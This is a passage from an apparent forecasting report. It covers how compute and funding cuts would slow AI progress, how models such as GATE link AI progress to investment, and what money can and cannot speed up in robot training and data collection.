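A tenfold cut followed by renewed growth causes about the same delay as a freeze with no cut. At this rate of growth, the developer regains its old level of compute in 20 months. How soon growth resumes therefore matters as much as the depth of the cut. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. A slower recovery would bring the third row closer to the fourth.

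### Other estimates of how research depends on compute

In Gan's model, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress 3.2-fold, about half as much as in the adapted AI Futures Model. The elasticity of one half explains only part of the difference. The model also has no separate term for training, so a lack of compute slows the search for better methods but does not limit how much the developer can train with them. This corresponds to b = 0 in the slowdown formula.

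Other estimates of the elasticity are close to Gan's. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading US developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies an elasticity of 0.51. The equation Tadepalli uses has an exponent of 0.45 on R&D compute, so a tenfold cut in compute would slow software progress by a factor of 2.8 if labor stayed the same.

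Putting different elasticities into the slowdown formula gives these results for a tenfold cut:

| Elasticity of research effort to compute | Fall in research effort | Slowdown if b = 0.5 | Slowdown if b = 1 | Slowdown if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 4-fold | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.3 |

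Almost all of these fall between 3.5 and 8. In the table, the slowdown is at least fourfold even with an elasticity of 0.4, because the shortage of training compute remains. The models differ more in whether they count that shortage separately than in their elasticity.

The higher elasticities become more plausible as AI takes over research, because AI researchers also run on chips. If experimental compute has an exponent of 0.5 and the number of AI researchers has an exponent of 0.25, the total elasticity is 0.75. The second exponent is smaller because ten researchers working in parallel achieve less than one who works ten times as fast.

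These calculations assume that the elasticity stays the same across a tenfold change, which may not be true. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the objection that progress depends on compute-heavy experiments, so that extra research labor eventually stops helping. If labor is a poor substitute for compute, each further halving of compute reduces research effort by a larger factor. Suppose research effort is the harmonic mean of labor and compute, which start out equal. The elasticity is then 0.5 for small changes, but ten times as much compute raises research effort only 1.8-fold, while a tenfold cut reduces it 5.5-fold. Researchers' estimates of how much more they could do with ten times the compute may therefore understate the harm from losing nine-tenths of it.

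Smaller cuts would slow progress less. For example, the cap that Larsen and Dean propose would reduce capabilities research from 64% to 15% of compute in their illustrative company, a 4.3-fold cut. Under the worked example's assumptions, progress would be about 3.2 times slower. Their one-year delay is not directly comparable, because the compute allowed under the cap would keep growing with the developer's total compute.

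A funding cut would act like a cap on AI R&D compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect such a cap to slow progress immediately. They also consider a rule that developers may use only older models for their research, which would reduce AI assistance but not compute. They expect this rule to have more of its effect over the longer term.

### Catching up after a pause in spending

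When the money comes back, the developer might quickly reach the level it would have had without the cut, or it might continue from where it stopped at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes these possibilities for a developer that pauses larger training runs, and concludes that the outcome would be somewhere between them. "Overhang" is how much developers could quickly improve their systems if a restriction ended.

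Much depends on how well a developer could use a large amount of compute without having worked up to it. AI Impacts, a research group, asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if a developer had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute matters most and a developer with new money can catch up, but if it would have been much worse, the research done in the intervening years mattered more. A developer would also probably do better on a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 FLOP the year before.

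In the worked example with a sixfold slowdown, a developer that got its old compute back would regain only about six weeks of progress in total, even if the cut had lasted for years. Its better software would let it progress about 1.6 times as fast as it used to at that level of capability, but this advantage would fade as the easier improvements ran out.

Catching up is much easier if chips keep accumulating during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a developer that halted capabilities research for 12 months would have four times as much compute at the end and could do research twice as fast. It would then need about 11 months to finish work that normally takes 18, so the halt would delay completion by only five months.

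That result applies to a developer that stops by choice or by government order while its data centers keep growing. A developer that has run out of money isn't buying chips, so it has no reserve of compute to use later. It would also have to wait for new capacity, unless other companies had kept building and had some to rent.

AI Impacts adds that a developer that falls behind may also miss out on revenue, investment, data and researchers, which makes full recovery less likely. It doubts that there is a close historical parallel in which a technology's main input grew steadily until an outside force stopped it, so the speed of recovery is largely a guess.

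### A cut at one company and a cut everywhere

A developer that loses compute while its rivals keep theirs can still learn from those rivals. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month.

Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed and a rival at the same level suffers a tenfold cut. The rival's own research then supplies only 1/3.2 of the leader's speed. It falls behind until there is enough to copy to make up the difference:

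(1 − 1/3.2) / 0.106 ≈ 6.4 months.

After that, it would stay about six months behind and advance as fast as the leader. This is probably too optimistic, because Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit an assumed scenario, and a developer needs compute to train a model even if it copies the methods. But a company that can copy its rivals should slow down by much less than the sixfold figure. If every developer lost nine-tenths of its compute, none could catch up this way.

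A cut that hit only the leading developers would also slow the companies behind them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower progress at US companies would slow Chinese companies too, which would have weaker models to distill (use as teachers for their own models) and worse algorithms to steal. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

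The frontier could move faster than this if rivals took over the leader's chips. If OpenAI alone lost its funding, most of the world's AI compute would be unaffected. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, but OpenAI kept its compute, so these delays are weak evidence of how it would cope with a tenfold cut. Even if funding fell worldwide, developers that still had money could rent idle chips. Compute would fall tenfold everywhere only if owners switched off most of their machines because the electricity cost more than the work was worth, or if governments restricted their use.

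## Models in which progress attracts further investment

The delays calculated so far assume a spending path that stays the same whatever AI can do. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, use OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030. In their model, that spending would stay the same even if AI could do month-long tasks two years early. Economists call such an input exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the model. Spending is endogenous when the model calculates it from its own results.

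When spending is endogenous, investment buys compute, which developers use to build AI that can do more of the tasks people are paid for. AI doing those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. Expectations can also attract investment before any output appears, as when lenders committed money to Anthropic before its revenue surged.

An exogenous spending path is enough to answer a question such as "what if spending stays flat until 2030?", because the condition specifies the spending. A forecaster who wants to estimate how likely that condition is, or to give a single date averaged over all conditions, also has to consider how progress would change spending.

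### Spending in earlier forecasting models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI and when a developer would be willing to pay for it. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP in the early 2040s. She based the 1% limit on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

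In 2023, Epoch AI released its Direct Approach calculator, which extrapolates a faster trend. It starts from an estimated $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and lets the cost grow about 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year. The limit is uncertain, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If the trend implies spending of v and the limit is l, the calculator uses

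l × (1 − e^(−v/l)).

Spending therefore follows the trend closely at first and levels off gradually. When the trend reaches the limit, spending is at 63% of the limit. With the default settings, the calculator gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also from 2023, added a feedback loop in which AI gradually automates work, including AI research, and investors raise their spending faster once AI can do enough useful work to get their attention.

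Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses an analysis by John Crox to compare Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters were close on spending growth, but they put algorithmic progress at around 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that error on a log scale. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AI that matches human abilities moved from 2043 to 2030.

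The level of spending is harder to compare because these models count only the cost of a single training run. For 2026, Cotra's path gives $1.4 billion and the Direct Approach calculator gives roughly $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. That much compute would cost about $180 million at $2.60 per H100-hour if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, though Anthropic's largest models may have cost much more. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, mostly for purposes other than final training runs. The projections were higher than the cost of most final training runs but far lower than the total a developer spends to produce and sell a model.

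### How GATE works

Investment is central to Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, divides the loop between AI progress and investment into three modules: compute, automation and production. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who runs the whole world economy, decides how much of each year's output to invest.

**Compute.** The world's stock of AI chips, Q, is measured in operations per year. It changes according to

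dQ/dt = N × H − 0.3 × Q.

N is the part of investment that ends up as chips, H is the number of operations a year that one dollar of chips provides, and 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. H starts at 10^18. Building quickly costs extra, because factories and suppliers can't expand at once. To get chips worth N, the planner has to spend

I = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × N × H / Q)^χ − 1].

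The default values are χ = 4 and a = 2 years. When the planner adds few chips relative to the existing stock, I is almost the same as N. When it adds many, the cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the number of chips.

This formula makes it very expensive to add chips quickly. GATE starts with about 10^28 operations a year of usable AI compute and $200 billion of annual investment, which adds about 1.3 times the existing stock per year. If the planner instead spent $25 trillion on chips, 125 times as much, it would add about 5.4 times the stock per year, which is just over four times as many chips.

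The planner can also pay for research into better chips and better software. Software efficiency, S, follows the same kind of equation as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, with research spending, R, as the input:

(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × R^λ / S^φ,

where θ is a constant and φ again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chip efficiency follows an equation of the same form. The default value of λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. Growth also slows as software approaches a limit of 10,000 times its starting efficiency, and chips have a limit of their own.

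Effective compute is Q × S. Better software improves every chip already in use, without the new purchases that a better chip design requires. Unlike the AI Futures Project's adapted model, GATE has no separate term for compute used in experiments, so more chips in GATE do not directly speed up the search for better methods.

**Automation.** The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. AI can already do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start, and the default requirement for doing all of them is a training run of 10^36.5 effective FLOP. The share rises in a straight line on a log scale between 10^30.6 and 10^36.5:

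f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9.

Each tenfold increase in adjusted training compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. The adjustment reflects that a model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer, which is equivalent to at most about a 300-fold increase in training compute. Even with this adjustment, the largest training run must grow about 230-fold before AI can do more tasks than it could at the start.

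The compute left for running AI creates "digital workers". Replacing one person takes about 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest tasks and about 10^24 on the hardest.

**Production.** World output is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35,

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is a constant and W is the total work that people and AI do. Tasks depend on one another, so W is not a simple sum:

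W = (∫ W_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65.

W_i is the amount of work done on task i, and the integral runs over all tasks. Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the least work done on them limit the total. Suppose unlimited digital workers took over 30% of tasks. If nobody changed jobs and capital stayed the same, output would rise by only 43%. If the people who used to do those tasks moved to the remaining ones, output would rise by about 80%.

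**The planner's choice.** Everyone's consumption and all investment must fit within Y. The planner chooses them to maximize

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt,

where c is consumption per person, n is population growth, β is 5% a year and η is 1.45. Consumption in the distant future counts for less, and an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. The planner invests up to the point where giving up another dollar of consumption now would no longer be worth the future gain. As AI raises output, that future gain and the money available to invest both change, which closes the loop.

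**Uncertainty.** In the basic version, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task. An optional addition replaces this knowledge with beliefs. For example, the planner might give a 50% chance that automation can never exceed half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can reach 100%. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the planner rules out the first possibility. The other two keep their ratio and rise to 60% and 40%. (The online documentation by Epoch AI gives 55% and 45% for this example, because it divides the rejected 50% equally, but that does not follow the rule in the paper.)

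Two more additions make the model's forecasts less optimistic. One reduces the apparent return on research, because a company that pays for a discovery can't keep all its benefits. The other prevents people whose tasks are automated from moving to other tasks.

### How much the planner invests

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a short post announcing the GATE model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. With default settings, the model's planner immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, which the post calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The nine largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is less than 4% of that.

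The model's planner invests in AI long before AI produces much, to bring full automation forward. When AI can do 30% of tasks, the world economy may already be growing by more than 20% a year, compared with about 3% in recent history. Under the model's default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

The optional additions reduce these numbers less than Potlogea and Ho expected. Lowering the return on research barely changes investment in the first year, probably because most of the money goes to chips. When they also gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. With all three additions, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

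Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts and recommends using them to identify broad patterns. One condition is that investment is optimal, so the $25 trillion figure is a poor guide to what investors will do.

### Why actual spending is so much lower

People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from their work, and Potlogea and Ho argue that the chance to automate much of it could justify enormous spending in advance. A rough calculation gives the size of the incentive. Suppose full automation is 15 years away, is certain to happen and is worth $50 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, bringing it forward by one year is worth, in trillions of dollars,

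50 / 1.05^15 ≈ 24.

Now take private investors who think full automation has a 50% chance of being possible, expect to keep a fifth of its value and require a 10% return. To them, the same year is worth

0.5 × 0.2 × 50 / 1.10^15 ≈ 1.2.

The probability, the share and the required return are invented, so the second result is close to actual spending only by coincidence. But none of the three values is extreme, and together they reduce the incentive 20-fold.

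The planner in GATE also counts benefits to everyone, while competing companies pass much of the benefit to customers through lower prices. GATE's correction for this applies only to research. Real chip owners may also fail to capture the full value of what their chips produce, which would reduce investment in hardware.

GATE represents delays as added costs, so the planner can get more chips this year if it pays enough, even though a real chip factory can't make any until it is finished. In a sample of 635 factory projects cited in *GATE*, the time from construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that AI can do physical work without robots. Each of these simplifications makes early investment look more profitable than it is.

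Potlogea and Ho also list possible taxes, future regulation and investors' reluctance to believe in unprecedented change as possible causes of the gap, but say they can't identify the main one. They still take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but say this has to be weighed against the harm AI development could do.

GATE alone can't establish that the world is underinvesting. That would be true if the gap between actual investment and the level GATE calculates as optimal comes mostly from investors' mistakes or from benefits they can't capture. But if the gap comes mostly from delays, missing robots or doubts that turn out to be right, investors may have a better model than GATE. The cause also affects the forecast, because investors who have been too cautious could change their minds quickly, while a shortage of factories would remain.

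### What reviewers said

An economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI praised its treatment of hardware and software but wanted it to include taxes, subsidies and other forces that move investment away from the level the planner would choose. Some of these forces would raise investment. For example, companies may overinvest to secure a future monopoly in a market where the winner takes almost everything. The reviewer also doubted that the world does too little AI research, because developers ignore both the risks and the benefits to others.

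The same reviewer questioned the fixed value of ρ. AI that helps experienced workers today could replace or supervise them later, so the tasks that hold back output would change. The value of ρ largely determines how much extra output partial automation produces, and therefore how much can be reinvested. The reviewer also asked for the adjustment costs to be justified more clearly. Epoch AI chose the fourth power by judgment, because chip production is harder to expand than ordinary capital, and this choice greatly affects the results.

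Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose equation Tadepalli used, made the opposite criticism, that GATE's projected progress was too slow. Even its most aggressive preset scenario was much slower than Greenblatt's median expectation. In a review, Greenblatt thought GATE improved on Davidson's model in how it turns money from AI automation into more chip factories, but called some of its other assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that does research faster or better than people. Such AI might also find ways to build factories sooner.

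Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion unless the whole economy grows by about 1,000% a year. On the skeptics' criticism, they warn that adding more and more obstacles risks forcing the model to produce the result its makers want. They conclude that nobody should be confident either that AI will cause explosive growth or that it won't.

Greenblatt's objection concerns how quickly compute and research turn into capability. GATE probably makes this too slow if AI comes to do most AI research. The economist's objections mostly concern how capability turns into investment, and GATE's treatment of this is far from observed behavior. The second problem is worse for a forecast that depends on funding. A forecaster can partly avoid it by replacing the planner's choice with an assumed spending path, but then progress no longer affects investment in the model.

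### How the loop widens the range of outcomes

An example with invented numbers shows what a forecaster misses by ignoring the effect of progress on investment. Developers spend $100 billion in a first period, with equal chances that AI's time horizon doubles once or twice. In one case, they spend $200 billion in a second period regardless of the result. In the other, investors respond to the result, providing $300 billion after two doublings but only $100 billion after one. Average second-period spending is $200 billion in both cases.

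If the first result reflects how good current methods are, each $100 billion spent in the second period again buys two doublings after an early success and one after a disappointment. If it was luck, each $100 billion buys 1.5 doublings on average in either case.

| Second-period spending | What the first result meant | Total doublings after early success | Total doublings after early disappointment | Gap |
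|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Quality of methods | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Responds to results | Quality of methods | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Fixed | Luck | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Responds to results | Luck | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

If the first result reflects the quality of the methods, investors' response doubles the gap. The chance of reaching a milestone that takes seven doublings rises from 0% to 50%, while the chance of reaching one that takes three falls from 100% to 50%. If the first result is luck, the gap quadruples, because extra funding turns a temporary lead into a lasting one.

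Rising costs would weaken this effect. Under GATE's default formula and starting stock, spending $300 billion in a year buys only about 1.5 times as many chips as spending $100 billion. Lead times would also delay part of the effect, whether it is upward or downward.

The Direct Approach calculator does not model the effect of progress on investment. Each simulation draws spending growth and the rate of algorithmic progress separately, so a run with unusually fast progress gets no extra money. This makes very early and very late dates less likely than they would be if faster progress attracted more investment. Epoch AI notes that such extrapolations can nevertheless produce wider ranges than models of what drives spending, and can overstate the chance of very long timelines. This is likely in part because they include cases in which spending levels off for decades even though further investment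 would be profitable.

GATE includes the feedback loop between AI progress and investment, but it does not simulate progress falling short of expectations. Even with the uncertainty addition, AI always reaches the highest level of automation that the planner thought possible. The planner can start cautiously and then see more automation than it expected, but it never invests heavily and then cuts back because AI has stopped improving.

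## What money can and cannot speed up in robotics

GATE assumes that AI can do physical work without robots. In reality, someone has to build robots and teach them to handle objects. Money can buy robots and many hours of recorded practice. It is less clear how much money can help robots cope with unfamiliar objects and places, which is their main weakness today.

### Who funds robotics and why

Many investors expect robots to cost less than employees. Agility Robotics rents out a humanoid robot called Digit, which moves containers in a warehouse and works shifts at a bearing factory. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) gives Agility's own estimate that Digit costs $10 to $12 an hour to run, compared with about $30 for a human worker. Customers pay a subscription of roughly $8,500 a month rather than the running cost, so Digit must do about 283 hours of work a month at human speed to match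 a $30 hourly wage.

*Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that ran 20 hours a day for 30 days at a third of human speed would do as much work as a person does in 200 hours. At Agility's subscription price, that work would cost $42.50 per human hour. Agility published its figures while preparing to list its shares, so they are probably optimistic.

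Employers also want robots for jobs they can't fill. The US construction industry is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers, but building sites change constantly, which makes them much harder for robots than warehouses.

Other investors hope for a general-purpose robot. Nayler and Vickery (2026) note in *Robots* that the humanoid company Figure raised $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots. The valuation works out to about $260 million per robot shipped, so it depends almost entirely on what later robots will do. Rivière and Denain think a home robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000.

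The Chinese government treats humanoid robots as a strategic industry. In 2023 its industry ministry called for mass production by 2025. In 2025 the government announced a venture fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technology, which it expects to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years.

AI and car companies also spend heavily on robots. Tesla is converting car production lines in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus humanoid and aims to make a million a year, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026). Amazon has built a robot control model with 62 billion parameters and runs it on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Companies like these pay for much of this work from their own budgets, so venture funding totals don't include it.

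Two series track venture funding for robotics. PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) covers the whole world but has no category for self-driving cars. The series from F-Prime, a venture capital firm, includes self-driving cars but counts only US, European and Israeli companies (*State of Robotics H1 2025*, F-Prime, 2025). Its latest figures come from *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026).

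| Series | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, robotics worldwide | $13.7 billion | $27.7 billion | No figure |
| F-Prime, robotics including self-driving cars | $19.9 billion | $22.1 billion | $60.7 billion (projected) |
| F-Prime, humanoids and robot foundation models only | $2.0 billion | $6.1 billion | No figure |

The projection for 2026 looks fairly safe, because companies had already raised $50.7 billion by the end of September. Even without the $16 billion round raised by Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, the total would be about twice the 2025 figure. But the full $60.7 billion is only about 6% of what the nine largest cloud companies are spending on capital equipment this year.

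Most of this money does not pay for teaching robots new skills. In PitchBook's 2025 total, $8 billion went to defense and security robots, mainly drones, and only $3.4 billion to robot software and AI. Some of the announced money may also never arrive. The German company Neura Robotics announced a round of up to $1.4 billion in June 2026, but it will receive the full amount only if it reaches milestones, according to Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026).

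### What it costs to teach a robot

Language models learned from text already on the internet. Nobody had made a comparable record of how hands and arms move, so robot developers have to create one.

In teleoperation, the traditional method of collecting training data, a person steers a robot through a task while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. A reporter for Understanding AI, a newsletter, watched men in China use virtual reality headsets to make humanoids open fridges, sweep up trash and move pillows. Developers then train a model on the recordings to predict the next movement from the camera images and an instruction.

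Suppose a company employs 1,000 operators who each record 2,000 hours a year, for a total of two million hours. At an assumed $50 an hour for wages, equipment and supervision, the cost is $100 million. If each operator uses a $40,000 robot that lasts two years, the robots account for $10 of the $50.

Two million hours would be far more than any known training set contains. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* gives the figures for Scale AI, which sells training data, and Open X-Embodiment, a collection from 21 institutions. The largest totals come from Generalist AI, a startup that publishes reports on its own models.

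| Training data | Hours | Two million hours would be |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | About 2,000 | 1,000 times as much |
| ABC-130K, the largest open set of robot demonstrations | 3,500 | 570 times as much |
| Scale AI's collection | Over 100,000 | Up to 20 times as much |
| Generalist's GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 | 7 times as much |
| Generalist's GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 | Up to 4 times as much |

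Skild AI, another developer of robot models, raised $1.4 billion in 2026. The two million hours of data would cost $100 million, a fourteenth of that amount, so a lack of money no longer explains why the data does not exist.

The hours in the table include different kinds of data. Generalist trained the base versions of GEN-0 and GEN-1 on recordings of people wearing cheap sensors, with no robot data. Recording people this way costs less than teleoperation, and they work at a natural speed, while teleoperators are slow because they can't feel what the robot touches. But a model trained on these recordings must still learn how a particular robot moves. Karl Pertsch, who helped organize Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that "human data alone is not a silver bullet" and that robots need a lot of robot data for fine control.

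Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. If the 1,000 operators all folded the same shirts in the same room, most of the $100 million would be wasted. Sending them to thousands of homes and workplaces would cost more per hour but teach the robots more.

Training the model is cheap by comparison. Epoch AI found that as of August 2025, the largest models for robots that handle objects used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields, even counting the compute used to train the language and image models that many robot models build on. The largest training effort specific to robots used about 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $180,000 at $2.60 per H100-hour and 40% of maximum speed.

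Several companies with strong robot models also train far larger language models. Epoch AI concluded from this that they had enough compute for robotics but couldn't use it well, probably because of scarce data and hardware limits. If so, giving a robot developer ten times as many chips would achieve little until it had more data, and cutting its compute budget would do less harm than the same cut at OpenAI. If the data shortage eased, developers could quickly scale up with compute that already exists. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out compute used to generate training data, and robot models have grown since, so the gap in training compute between robot and language models may now be smaller.

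Robot developers also have less freedom to make models bigger. A language model can run in a distant data center and respond slowly, but a robot must react quickly, often using only the chips it carries. As SemiAnalysis explains, developers first work out what a robot can run and then design a model to fit.

### Simulation and physical trials

Simulation lets developers replace some recorded hours with compute. Figure taught its robot to walk by letting a virtual copy try millions of times, fitting years of practice into a few hours. Nearly every humanoid company now teaches walking this way. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single control program on about 1,000 simulated bodies that differed in shape and number of legs, and the program worked on real robots without further training.

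Handling objects is harder to simulate, because small errors in friction or contact can determine whether the robot holds an object or drops it. A robot that starts with random movements may also never succeed, and so have nothing to learn from. In a 2017 experiment described by Understanding AI, a simulated robot hand took 50 hours to learn to hammer a nail, even with detailed feedback along the way. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and used better technique.

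More recently, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated settings. Their model could then do several real tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. They did not test it on cloth, rope, food or tight-fitting parts. Nvidia says that artificial data let it develop one of its robot models in 36 hours, instead of the nearly three months it would have taken to collect data by hand. Neither result suggests that simulation alone will be enough for delicate work.

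The last expense is testing. Software developers can run thousands of tests at once on rented computers. Robot developers need either good simulators or real machines with someone to put the objects back after each attempt, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out.

High reliability takes many trials to establish. If a robot fails each trial with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 successes in a row, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. If each trial takes two minutes including the reset, 3,000 trials take 100 hours on one robot or one hour on 100 robots, and the developer has to repeat them after changing the model.

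Money therefore shortens collection and testing mainly by letting a company do more at once. With 4,000 operators, the two million hours would take three months instead of a year, though the company would need four times as many robots. It is harder to shorten the sequence of trying a model, finding what it does badly and deciding what to record next. Generalist has announced new models about every four or five months.

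### Evidence that more data and compute help

In language modeling, prediction error falls along a smooth curve as data and compute increase, which lets developers estimate what more spending will buy. GEN-0 was Generalist's attempt to show the same for robots. It trained versions of the model on different amounts of data and then adapted each one to 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More initial data reduced errors on all 16. The errors followed a power law,

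L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of initial data, D_c is a constant and α measures how quickly more data helps.

The exponent relating error to the amount of data matters a great deal for a forecast that depends on funding. With an exponent of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, ten times as much data halves the error. Suppose a developer has 500,000 hours of data and adds 10,000 a week. After a year it will have 1.02 million hours. If a funding cut halves the rate of collection, it will have 760,000. Its error will be only about 9% higher than planned, but it will reach the planned error a year late.

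A lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will finish a task, so Generalist also compared models on real robots, with judges who did not know which model they were watching. Success rates rose with the amount of initial data. The one-billion-parameter model stopped improving as the data grew, but the six- and seven-billion-parameter models continued to improve.

GEN-1, which Generalist described in April 2026, provides a further test. This table gives success rates on the three tasks for which the company published a full comparison.

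| Task | No initial training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task and folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. The gain from no initial training to GEN-0 is good evidence that broad data helps. The gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to attribute to one cause, because Generalist used more data, more compute and better methods, and also let the robots improve through practice. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% success on every task. Its run of 200 boxes without human help is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

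Independent evidence supports this but is less precise. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, combined results from 327 papers and found that robot performance improves with data, model size and compute along a power law. The papers cover different robots and tasks, and researchers are more likely to publish successes, so the exact rates may be unreliable. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained on single tasks under more controlled conditions. Across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

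Together, these results make it likely that paying for more varied data will improve robots, but forecasters cannot yet use them to estimate how much more reliable another $100 million would make robots on an unfamiliar task.

### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026, using whichever robot did each task best. They left out most industrial robots, which only repeat programmed movements.

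| Status in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| In limited real-world use | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a large building |
| Working in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Major limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
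| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots did best at moving around, because a position error of ten centimeters rarely matters when a robot crosses a room but matters a lot when it picks up a glass. Warehouse robots can handle fragile and heavy items with over 99% reliability, but their owners design the surroundings to suit them.

Robots' results depend heavily on the objects they handle, as in laundry folding. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. The startup Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took the robot at least ten times as long as a person.

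The report identifies the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one setting. That can be enough in a factory, but a household robot would need to cope with new pans and rearranged furniture. Physical Intelligence had the best evidence of transfer. One of its models learned from about 104 homes and could tidy homes it had never seen, and another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

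Speed was less of a problem for household work, since people can leave a robot working while they are out. But *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks.

Transfer has improved since February. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August, describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. That month, Skild released a model called S1 that can also learn new tasks from people.

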